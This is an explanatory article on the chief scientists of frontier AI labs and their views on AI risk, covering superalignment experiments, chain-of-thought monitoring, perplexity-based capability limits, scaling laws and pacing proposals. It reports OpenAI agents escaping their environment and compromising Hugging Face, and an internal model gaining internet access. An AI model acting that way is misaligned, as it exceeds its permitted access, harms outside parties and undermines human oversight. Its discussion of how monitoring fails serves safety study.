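# Chief scientists of frontier AI labs and their views on AI risk

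## What a chief scientist does, and who has held the post

Most frontier labs, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models, have a senior scientist, usually called the chief scientist, who sets the direction of research or speaks for it. People who have held the post disagree about how dangerous the work is. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no lab understands how to align and monitor its systems well enough to keep scaling them responsibly at full speed for much longer. Yann LeCun, who was chief AI scientist at Meta until the end of 2025, has for years dismissed the fear that AI could wipe out humanity.

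Much of the dispute concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a capable person. OpenAI defines it differently, as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI's definition requires AI to beat people rather than match them, but only at work that somebody pays for. The definition matters when a scientist predicts when AGI will arrive. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, told staff in August 2026 that AGI felt "close at hand", in a message Google published in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, and he could be right under one definition and wrong under the other. Superintelligence goes further than AGI and means AI well beyond the best humans in most fields.

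Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers and users intend, and to act by human values in situations their instructions don't cover. Loss of control, the feared result of failed alignment, means people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has tried to quantify the approach to that point in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company will treat AI research as automated once its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or once AI progress reaches twice its earlier pace and automation plausibly accounts for much of the change.

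### The powers of the post

No law or industry standard defines the job. A chief scientist may set the research agenda, decide which projects get computing power, or help decide whether a model is released. Some have none of these powers and only speak publicly on the company's behalf.

Pachocki runs research at OpenAI. Constantin (2026) describes him that way in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, and the Lifeboat Foundation's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist*, a summary of his interview with the journal Nature, credits him with leading the development of the firm's most advanced systems. In his own essay, Pachocki gives an example of the choices involved. He writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research, but puts automated AI research and automated alignment research first because he and his colleagues think them more urgent.

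It is less clear whether he could also slow the company down. OpenAI published his essay three days after releasing its GPT-6 Astra model. On the same day, it published figures showing that its researchers now get 3.1 days of machine work for every day of their own, as Constantin noted. OpenAI did pause parts of its frontier-model development over the summer, after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios attributes the pause to the company but doesn't say who made the decision.

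The experience of Pachocki's predecessor, Ilya Sutskever, suggests that a chief scientist may not control computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new alignment team that Sutskever co-led. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received it. Sutskever's most consequential act in those years was voting, as a board member, to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Altman returned within days. Sutskever lost his board seat, and he left the company in May 2024.

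Jared Kaplan of Anthropic has the firmest authority over model releases of anyone discussed here, and his authority, too, comes from a second post. He is chief science officer, and in October 2024 the company also made him responsible scaling officer, succeeding Sam McCandlish, according to *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). He is not known to have been replaced since. Under the version of the policy in force since July 2026, the responsible scaling officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts, and interprets the policy where it requires judgment. The officer and the chief executive propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

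So one person helps lead the science and also signs off on its safety. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a critic objected that the 2024 revision had replaced tests fixed in advance with "the personal judgment of Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan" (Amodei is the chief executive). Anthropic says in the policy's changelog that tests written beforehand may miss new risks or set off false alarms, and that the best tests change too often for the board to approve each one ahead of time. These are fair reasons why fixed tests are hard to write, but they don't answer the critic's objection to relying on personal judgment. The company does have some checks. If staff report the officer's conduct, at least one board member must receive the report, and roughly once a year an outside reviewer examines whether the company followed its procedures, though not whether its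 decisions were good.

Kaplan probably has a third source of power as a founder. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its share offering, seven co-founders would together control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, though the trust elects a majority of the board. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that the group leaves out Mann, whom the company still calls a co-founder. Kaplan is one of the seven others usually counted as founders, so he is probably in the group.

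### Google's changes of August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, told staff that Demis Hassabis would stop running Google DeepMind, the group's main AI laboratory, and become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kenrick Cai of Reuters described the chief scientist title as newly created. Pichai and Hassabis both presented the move as a way to free Hassabis for long-range questions about AGI. Hassabis advises on models and research, and continues to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company.

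Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the laboratory's chief technology officer, took charge of it. As senior vice president he reports to Pichai and oversees the development of the Gemini models, frontier research and the Gemini app. In a memo that Axios quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, he told staff that they "must operate with absolute intention and velocity". Peers argued in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that Kavukcuoglu had already been running the laboratory day to day. If so, the new titles formalised an existing arrangement, and Kavukcuoglu's statements are at least as useful a guide to how fast Google will build as those of its chief scientist.

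Jeff Dean left in the same week. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) calls him chief scientist of Google DeepMind, while Nolan (2026), *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, calls him chief scientist of Google. Both titles have a basis, because when Google merged its two AI laboratories in April 2023, Pichai made Dean chief scientist of Google, serving both the merged laboratory and the separate Google Research division. His last day was 6 August, according to his post in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Leadership Shuffle*. He founded Discovery Loop with three colleagues, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. The company is a public benefit corporation that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering, and Alphabet is a founding investor.

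A Google spokesperson told Axios that the two moves were unconnected. They came when Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late. Nolan reported that Google had also recently lost Noam Shazeer, a co-lead of Gemini, to OpenAI, and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate, to Anthropic.

A third person at Google, Shane Legg, has held a similar title. He founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010 and became its "chief AGI scientist" after the merger. His post covers a narrower subject than Dean's did and is more closely tied to safety. As of 2025, he led an internal council that analyses the risks of AGI and recommends precautions.

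### Companies with two holders

Meta had two chief scientists for the second half of 2025. LeCun had founded its research laboratory in 2013 and became chief AI scientist in 2018, when he handed the management of AI research to someone else, as Hassabis did eight years later. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, named Shengjia Zhao chief scientist of the new Meta Superintelligence Labs and said that Zhao would set its research agenda. Zhao was a former OpenAI researcher who had worked on ChatGPT. LeCun said that his own role, long-term research, had not changed. During those months LeCun held the older and better-known title but had little to do with the models Meta was racing to build, so his views on risk were poor evidence of what the company would do.

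Microsoft splits the role between its AI division and the company as a whole. Karén Simonyan joined from the start-up Inflection AI in March 2024 as chief scientist of Microsoft AI, the division that builds the company's own models and consumer products. Eric Horvitz has been chief scientific officer of the whole company since 2020, and his brief covers science, ethics and policy. Horvitz has said more about risk than Simonyan. He told the BBC in January 2015 that he did not believe people would lose control of intelligent machines, but that was eight years before GPT-4 and may not be his present opinion. His more recent work deals with misuse. In a paper in Science in October 2025, he and colleagues showed that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders often missed them. They then worked with the suppliers on a fix, which caught most of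 the redesigned sequences but not all.

Yao Shunyu, another former OpenAI researcher, became chief AI scientist at the Chinese internet company Tencent in December 2025, reporting to its president. At the same time, Yao took direct charge of the department that builds Tencent's large language models.

| Name | Exact title | Organisation | Start | End | Next post |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
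| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | OpenAI | By 2019 (research director from 2015) | May 2024 | Co-founder, later chief executive, Safe Superintelligence |
| Jakub Pachocki | Chief scientist | OpenAI | May 2024 | In post, September 2026 | – |
| Jeff Dean | Chief scientist | Google | April 2023 | August 2026 | Co-founder, Discovery Loop |
| Demis Hassabis | Chief scientist (also chair of Google DeepMind) | Alphabet | August 2026 | None known | – |
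| Shane Legg | Chief AGI scientist | Google DeepMind | 2023 | None known | – |
| Jared Kaplan | Chief science officer | Anthropic | By October 2024 | None known | – |
| Yann LeCun | Chief AI scientist | Meta | 2018 | End of 2025 | Co-founder and executive chairman, AMI Labs |
| Shengjia Zhao | Chief scientist | Meta Superintelligence Labs | July 2025 | None known | – |
| Karén Simonyan | Chief scientist | Microsoft AI | March 2024 | None known | – |
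| Eric Horvitz | Chief scientific officer | Microsoft | 2020 | None known | – |
| Yao Shunyu | Chief AI scientist | Tencent | December 2025 | None known | – |

### xAI, a lab without an established chief scientist

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 and which is now called SpaceXAI, belongs on any list of frontier labs but has no row in the table. The nearest it had to a chief scientist was Jimmy Ba, a co-founder and University of Toronto researcher known for Adam, a method that much of the field uses to train neural networks. Ba led research and safety until he left in February 2026. On his way out he predicted that recursive self-improvement loops would probably be running within twelve months, a forecast that falls due in February 2027. By the end of March all eleven of Musk's co-founders had gone. No later holder of the title is known, which leaves Musk as the main public voice on risk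 at a company where he is also the owner with most to gain from speed.

### The 2023 statement on extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that several of these scientists had the chance to sign. It called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Hassabis signed it, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. He was then running Google DeepMind and did not yet have a chief scientist's title. LeCun did not sign, and The Decoder noted at the time that he and Meta were absent. Pachocki, Zhao, Simonyan and Yao had not yet taken up their present posts. The statement did not estimate how likely extinction is or propose a way to prevent it, so people who otherwise disagreed about AI could sign it.

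## Whether AI smarter than people can be aligned: Sutskever and Pachocki

Ilya Sutskever signed the 2023 extinction statement, and Jakub Pachocki, his successor as OpenAI's chief scientist, worries about AI for much the same reasons. Both think that more computing power will produce AI smarter than people. Developers train such systems rather than design them, so they don't fully understand what they have made, and good behaviour in training may not carry over to situations the training didn't cover. If people also can't correct a system much smarter than themselves, developers have to solve alignment before they build one.

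Pachocki makes the claim about computing power most firmly. In *An Alien Mind* he dates OpenAI's conviction to around 2017, when several of its projects kept improving as they grew, and he regards new algorithms "largely as discoveries along the path of scaling". Sutskever helped establish that view but has since qualified it. In December 2024 he told the NeurIPS conference that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, would end in its current form because the supply of data was not growing. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an age of scaling was giving way to an age of research, and that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

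OpenAI's figures support that remark better for the years before it than for the year after. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, but rapid improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. Better methods may explain part of the improvement, so Sutskever could still be right that ideas matter more than size. Neither Sutskever nor Pachocki doubts that AI will overtake people.

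Pachocki compares the study of AI models to neuroscience. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside a model but can't fully explain how it behaves. Sutskever made the related point at NeurIPS that systems become harder to predict the more they reason, just as the best human chess players can't foresee a chess program's moves.

The claim about training has the best evidence. When OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face, they followed a rule against manipulating people but violated other values that OpenAI had taught them in other settings. The incident is weaker evidence that people won't be able to correct such systems, because OpenAI noticed, paused and investigated. On this point, Pachocki and Sutskever are extrapolating from systems that people can still stop to systems that people might not be able to stop.

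### Superalignment and the weak-to-strong experiment

In 2023, Sutskever and Jan Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which they gave four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligence. They conceded that nobody knew how to do this. Existing methods relied on people judging a model's answers, and people would not be able to judge the work of something much smarter than them. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, check it thoroughly, and then use large amounts of computing power to have it work on aligning stronger systems.

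Sutskever, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI published the team's best-known experiment, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, in December 2023. They couldn't test people supervising a superhuman AI, because none existed, so they had a small model supervise a large one. They trained the small model on correct answers to a task, had it label new examples, and trained the large model on those labels, which included mistakes. For comparison, they separately trained the large model on correct answers. Its score after that training was the "strong ceiling", the best it could be expected to reach.

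Their measure was the share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that the student made up:

performance gap recovered = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

Suppose the small model scores 60%, the large model trained on its labels scores 72%, and the large model trained on correct answers scores 80%. The fraction of the gap recovered is (72 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.6. It would be 0 if the large model trained on the small model's labels did no better than the small model, and 1 if it did as well as the large model trained on correct answers.

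When a model at the level of GPT-2 taught GPT-4, ordinary training recovered about half the gap on a set of language tasks. The researchers raised this to nearly 80% by also rewarding GPT-4 for keeping its own confident answers when the teacher disagreed. Ordinary training usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap when the task was predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. This task was the closest to alignment, because developers use such predictions to teach assistants how to behave.

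Burns and colleagues pointed out two ways in which the real problem may be harder. Future models may be very good at imitating human mistakes, whereas GPT-4 was not especially good at imitating GPT-2's. GPT-4 had also been trained on a great deal of human writing about the tasks, so it may already have learned the answers and needed only slight guidance to produce them. The experiment also didn't test deception, since the student had no incentive to hide what it had learned. It showed that a weak supervisor can sometimes draw out a stronger model's knowledge, but not that it can give the model good values.

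The team lasted ten months. Leike resigned the same week as Sutskever, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI disbanded the rest of the team.

### Whether safety was the reason for removing Altman

There is little evidence that Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman in November 2023 to stop something dangerous, as many people assumed. The board said at the time only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed interim chief executive, wrote that it had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Reuters reported that researchers had sent the board a letter warning about a powerful discovery called Q*, but a source told The Verge that the board never received such a letter. In March 2024 the law firm WilmerHale, after a review for OpenAI, attributed the removal to a breakdown in trust and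 not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

Sutskever testified about Altman's removal in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing him of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Safety also played a part in the board's distrust. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted with Sutskever, said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The concerns about honesty and safety overlap, because a board can't oversee safety if it can't believe what its chief executive tells it. But Sutskever's memo was about Altman's honesty, and within days of the vote he said he deeply regretted his part in it.

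### Safe Superintelligence and gradual release

In June 2024 Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company planned to build one product, a safe superintelligence, and release nothing before it. Its founders wanted to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and they thought a company with nothing to sell would face less pressure to cut corners. An obvious weakness of the plan was that the first real test of the system's safety outside the laboratory would come when it was already superintelligent.

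By November 2025 Sutskever had partly moved away from this plan. He told Patel he now put more weight on releasing AI gradually and in advance, mainly because people can't imagine very powerful AI until they see it. He still saw merit in keeping out of the commercial race. He predicted that as AI came to feel more powerful, rival companies would grow more afraid of it and start to cooperate on safety. He thought capping the power of the strongest systems would help, but admitted he didn't know how to do it. A year later Pachocki proposed a way to set such a cap.

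### Pachocki's argument in "An Alien Mind"

Pachocki distinguishes two kinds of alignment. An AI has goal alignment if it tries to do what people have asked. It has value alignment if it holds to general principles when its instructions are unclear or conflicting, or when somebody is trying to mislead it. An agent with only goal alignment might break into a stranger's server to finish its task faster if nobody had told it not to. Pachocki's long-term concern is with values, and he wants future systems to keep them whether or not they believe that people are watching. In an April 2026 interview, in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, he described the question as which values a model "falls back on".

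Pachocki finds a weakness in each of the two training methods now in use. In one, developers reward good behaviour during reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Another AI usually grades the model's actions against written principles. Pachocki says this works well on average but depends on how many situations the training covers, and he cites the Hugging Face incident as an example of a gap in that coverage.

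The other method relies on what the model learns in pretraining. Developers add texts that encourage good conduct, or steer the model towards the better characters it has read about. These dispositions can weaken if developers then train the model hard enough on very difficult goals, because it can learn to distort its well-meaning reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal. Pachocki thinks this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model. Training for difficult goals also makes models more useful, so labs have a commercial incentive to do the training that can undermine this method.

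He also reports progress, describing GPT-6 Astra as significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but he doubts that such progress will stay ahead of general ability. Since no theory predicts how a model will behave in new situations, he considers the ability to check a model at least as important as the methods that align it.

OpenAI's main check is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. This is informative so long as developers don't train the model to make its reasoning look good, and so long as the model does much of its thinking in writing. Pachocki says both conditions are weakening as models work in more complicated settings and get smarter without writing anything out. He hopes to repair the method and combine it with monitors that examine the network's internal activity.

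For this reason Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to become the limit on AI progress. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, takes him to mean that labs will slow down voluntarily or governments will make them. But a lab can train a model it can't monitor, so the limit holds only if somebody enforces it. Pachocki therefore wants the labs' voluntary safety policies to become mandatory safety bars, conditions a developer must meet before continuing. Outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies would enforce them. Until these bars exist, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common, and he asks governments to make international coordination a top priority.

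He takes seriously one argument for speed, that defenders will need powerful, aligned AI. AI models are becoming better than people at breaking into computer systems, and he thinks there is little time to use the best models to secure critical systems. Later dangers include engineered pathogens and agents that go further than the criminals who launched them intended. But he refuses to let the need for defence become "an excuse for recklessness", and calls racing ahead at all costs absurd given the stakes.

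### Perplexity as a shared limit

A shared safety bar needs a measure of how capable a model is, and Pachocki proposed one on 22 November 2026 in a second essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He asked developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* defines perplexity as the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens that actually came next.

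perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gives the i-th token. If the model gives every actual token a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing at random among four tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity instead, called the loss.

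OpenAI has tracked this figure privately since at least 2019. Since GPT-3.5, it has measured it on internal code that it keeps out of the training data, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it had fallen to about 0.76, a drop in perplexity from roughly 2.7 to 2.1.

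Perplexity has advantages as a yardstick. Pachocki told MIT Technology Review that ordinary benchmarks are open to interpretation and easy to game, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race and Proposes Industry Slowdown* (2026). A lab can also measure perplexity before the later stages of training, and so before the model is most capable. Perplexity also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a limit on computing power alone would miss.

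The proposal's largest gap is that it doesn't account for what happens after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026) welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, but objected that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, as 凤凰网 reports in its account of Kaplan's reply, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

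Kaplan also fears that such a limit would push labs to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Pachocki has reason to share this fear, because he says that hard training gradually weakens a model's good dispositions.

Labs could also cheat. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), who write for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would satisfy any limit. An auditor would easily catch that trick but might miss subtler ones. They also warn that labs would keep discovering better algorithms while the limit held.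 If the limit then failed, or somebody stole the discoveries, the delayed progress could arrive very quickly. They still favour the proposal, preferably with restrictions on algorithmic research.

Pachocki concedes several problems. Labs test on different data, so nobody can compare their scores directly. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fix this with a shared test, though it would have to keep the test out of everyone's training data. It is harder to say what a given score means for safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A limit set at 0.70 might come too late or years too early. Pachocki has also left the industry to agree on where to set the first limit and what would allow a lab to cross it. The condition for crossing matters more, because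 without a definite test of monitoring, the labs would have no agreed way to tell when it was safe to go on.

### Calling for a slowdown while building an automated researcher

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn accuses Pachocki of a circular argument, in which the answer to the dangers of powerful AI is to build more powerful AI. He also finds this argument hard to reconcile with Pachocki's call for a slowdown.

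Pachocki replies that a lab's best choice on its own differs from the best choice for all labs together. He writes that the research community should not collectively pursue a great acceleration of AI research, at least in the short term. But he believes that a lab has to pursue it to stay at the frontier, and that a lab which slows down alone risks handing the future to one that doesn't. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls for a 'Stopping Point' on AI*, reports that he told MIT Technology Review an arms race was the scenario he feared most. These views are consistent, just as a country can consistently build weapons while it negotiates a treaty to limit them. But every lab can use the same reasoning, and if all of them do, none will slow down.

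Pachocki also argues in his defence that safety research has depended on progress in capability. Training on human feedback produced the first useful assistants and was also an advance in alignment, and researchers could read a model's reasoning only once there were reasoning models. An automated researcher could likewise work on alignment, as Sutskever's team hoped in 2023. The examples are fair, but the second also shows the risk, because Pachocki says reading a model's reasoning is becoming less reliable with later models. In April he said he didn't expect systems in 2026 that could take an instruction as broad as "Go solve alignment" and carry it out. If such systems arrive later, people will need to check their work, and he says the ability to do that is falling behind.

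His sincerity is easier to judge by what OpenAI gives up. 新浪网's *OpenAI首席科学家预警* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its strongest models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after an internal model gained limited access to the internet, and that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Publishing the perplexity figures was also a sacrifice, since competitors can use them to see where OpenAI stands. These sacrifices are real, but the pause lasted less than two weeks, and OpenAI itself decided when to end it.

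## Whether AI should build its successors, and who should set the pace: Kaplan, Hassabis and Legg

The automated researcher that OpenAI plans to build by 2028 might train its own successor. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks people should decide deliberately whether to allow this. He told the Guardian in December 2025 that the decision would come between 2027 and 2030, and called it in some ways "the ultimate risk".

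Kaplan was optimistic about aligning AI up to roughly human ability, but he worries about what happens when an AI about as smart as its makers builds a much smarter one, which then builds another, because nobody knows where that process ends. It could bring faster medical research, better computer security and more free time, or people could lose control. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the idea of AI building smarter AI to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines.

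Kaplan separates losing control of AI from misuse. If people lose control, they no longer know what the systems are doing, or whether the systems will let them run their own lives. Misuse happens when the systems obey somebody who wants to seize power. Precautions against one danger can worsen the other, since an AI that always did what its owner wanted would be easier to control but also more useful to a would-be dictator.

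A lab may never stop to make the decision Kaplan describes, because it could get most of the way to fully automated AI development in small steps, each easy to justify. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describing self-improvement as a broad spectrum. Labs have for years used models to write code that filters data and to make calculations on their chips more efficient. At the far end of the spectrum, each model would build the next without any human taking part or understanding what it did.

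### Scaling laws

Kaplan's confidence that AI will keep improving comes partly from his own research. In 2020 Kaplan, a physicist, worked with Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI on how a language model's loss, its error in predicting text, changes as the model grows. They found a regular pattern when neither data nor training time held the model back:

loss = (constant / number of parameters)^0.076

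Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model that training sets. Using ten times as many parameters cuts the loss by about 16% (10^−0.076 ≈ 0.84). The researchers found similar patterns for data and computing power. Because the curves showed no sign of levelling off over a very wide range, Kaplan had reason to expect bigger models to keep getting better. But by the same formula, halving the loss through size alone would take about 9,000 times as many parameters.

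In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the law. Kaplan's team had advised developers to use most of any extra computing power to train larger models. Hoffmann's team found that developers should increase model size and training data in equal proportion. They demonstrated this with Chinchilla, which outperformed a model four times its size by training on about four times as much text. They also added a minimum error to the formula, because even a perfect model can't always predict the next word.

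Neither version includes a date. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Thirteen models is a small sample, but the break shows how much the pace depends on spending and better methods, which the scaling laws don't predict. The laws also don't predict which abilities a given loss will bring, and Kaplan raised a version of this problem when he criticised Pachocki's proposed limit. The laws support Kaplan's expectation of better models more strongly than his date for AI that can build its successor.

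### Whether Anthropic would stop on its own

In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards for them. It dropped that promise in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. Kaplan told Time that it wouldn't "actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. Under the revised policy, Anthropic would delay development if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

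Kaplan argues that if the careful labs stop, the careless ones will set the pace. This is a reasonable argument against stopping alone, but in a close race any lab can doubt that it is the leader, so the condition for a delay may rarely be met. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Time he was concerned that without fixed limits, the danger might rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

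In June 2026 Anthropic called for labs, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began to build their successors, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*. A month later 1,386 employees of frontier labs signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read Anthropic's share-offering documents to mean that it wouldn't pace frontier development alone, and that it would lose to rivals if it failed to achieve recursive self-improvement.

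Anthropic did then slow down alone. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain a trained model. No incident had prompted the delay. He considered six weeks very substantial, since the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

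The AI Futures Project estimated a much smaller effect on dangerous capabilities. Its model gives a median delay of 2 to 3 days, which Lifland and his colleagues think is slightly too low. The delay is so short because research continues while the training run is on hold, so the company can recover much of the lost time. The estimate leaves out any safety gained in those six weeks. If the company uses them to make the weights harder to steal and the model better behaved, the pause could be worthwhile even though it hardly changes when dangerous capabilities arrive. But a six-week pause is poor evidence that Anthropic would accept a long one.

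Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future ones, and Amodei said this period could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). He suggests an initial legal minimum of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

| Waiting period, if labs keep to it throughout | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
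| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are Lifland's median estimates, and he stresses how uncertain they are. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same underlying model to estimate that the shorter wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are modest because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Amodei had hoped in September that pacing would provide "an extra year or two", but on these estimates his waiting periods would add a few months at most.

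Kaplan supports limits of this kind. In his article of 4 December, he wrote that uncertainty about alignment means "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". He wants labs to track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. He thinks these measures could work alongside Amodei's waiting period, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设"限速牌"，Anthropic回应* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic would stop altogether if it ceased to believe that AI could be built safely, but he gives no test for deciding this.

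### How much AI already speeds up AI research

Kaplan's decision is urgent only if AI can soon do most of the work of building AI. The labs have published several figures on this, but the figures measure different things.

OpenAI's figure from September 2026, 3.1 days of agent work for each day of human work, measures how long the agents run. It doesn't measure how much useful research they produce, since an agent might spend a day on something a person would have skipped. Anthropic reported in June that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its own software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Those figures measure who writes the code and how much, but research also involves deciding which experiments are worth running. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not reached full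 self-improvement.

Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind had looked for a change in its rate of progress and found no significant speed-up from AI. Its internal capability index had risen steadily. AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. This is compatible with Anthropic's 80%, because a model can write every line of a change that a person specified and corrected. However, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. He may have been referring to newer models, or using the term loosely for any help from AI. The October finding is better evidence because it is based on a measurement.

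The most direct test comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing data on performance, computing power, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

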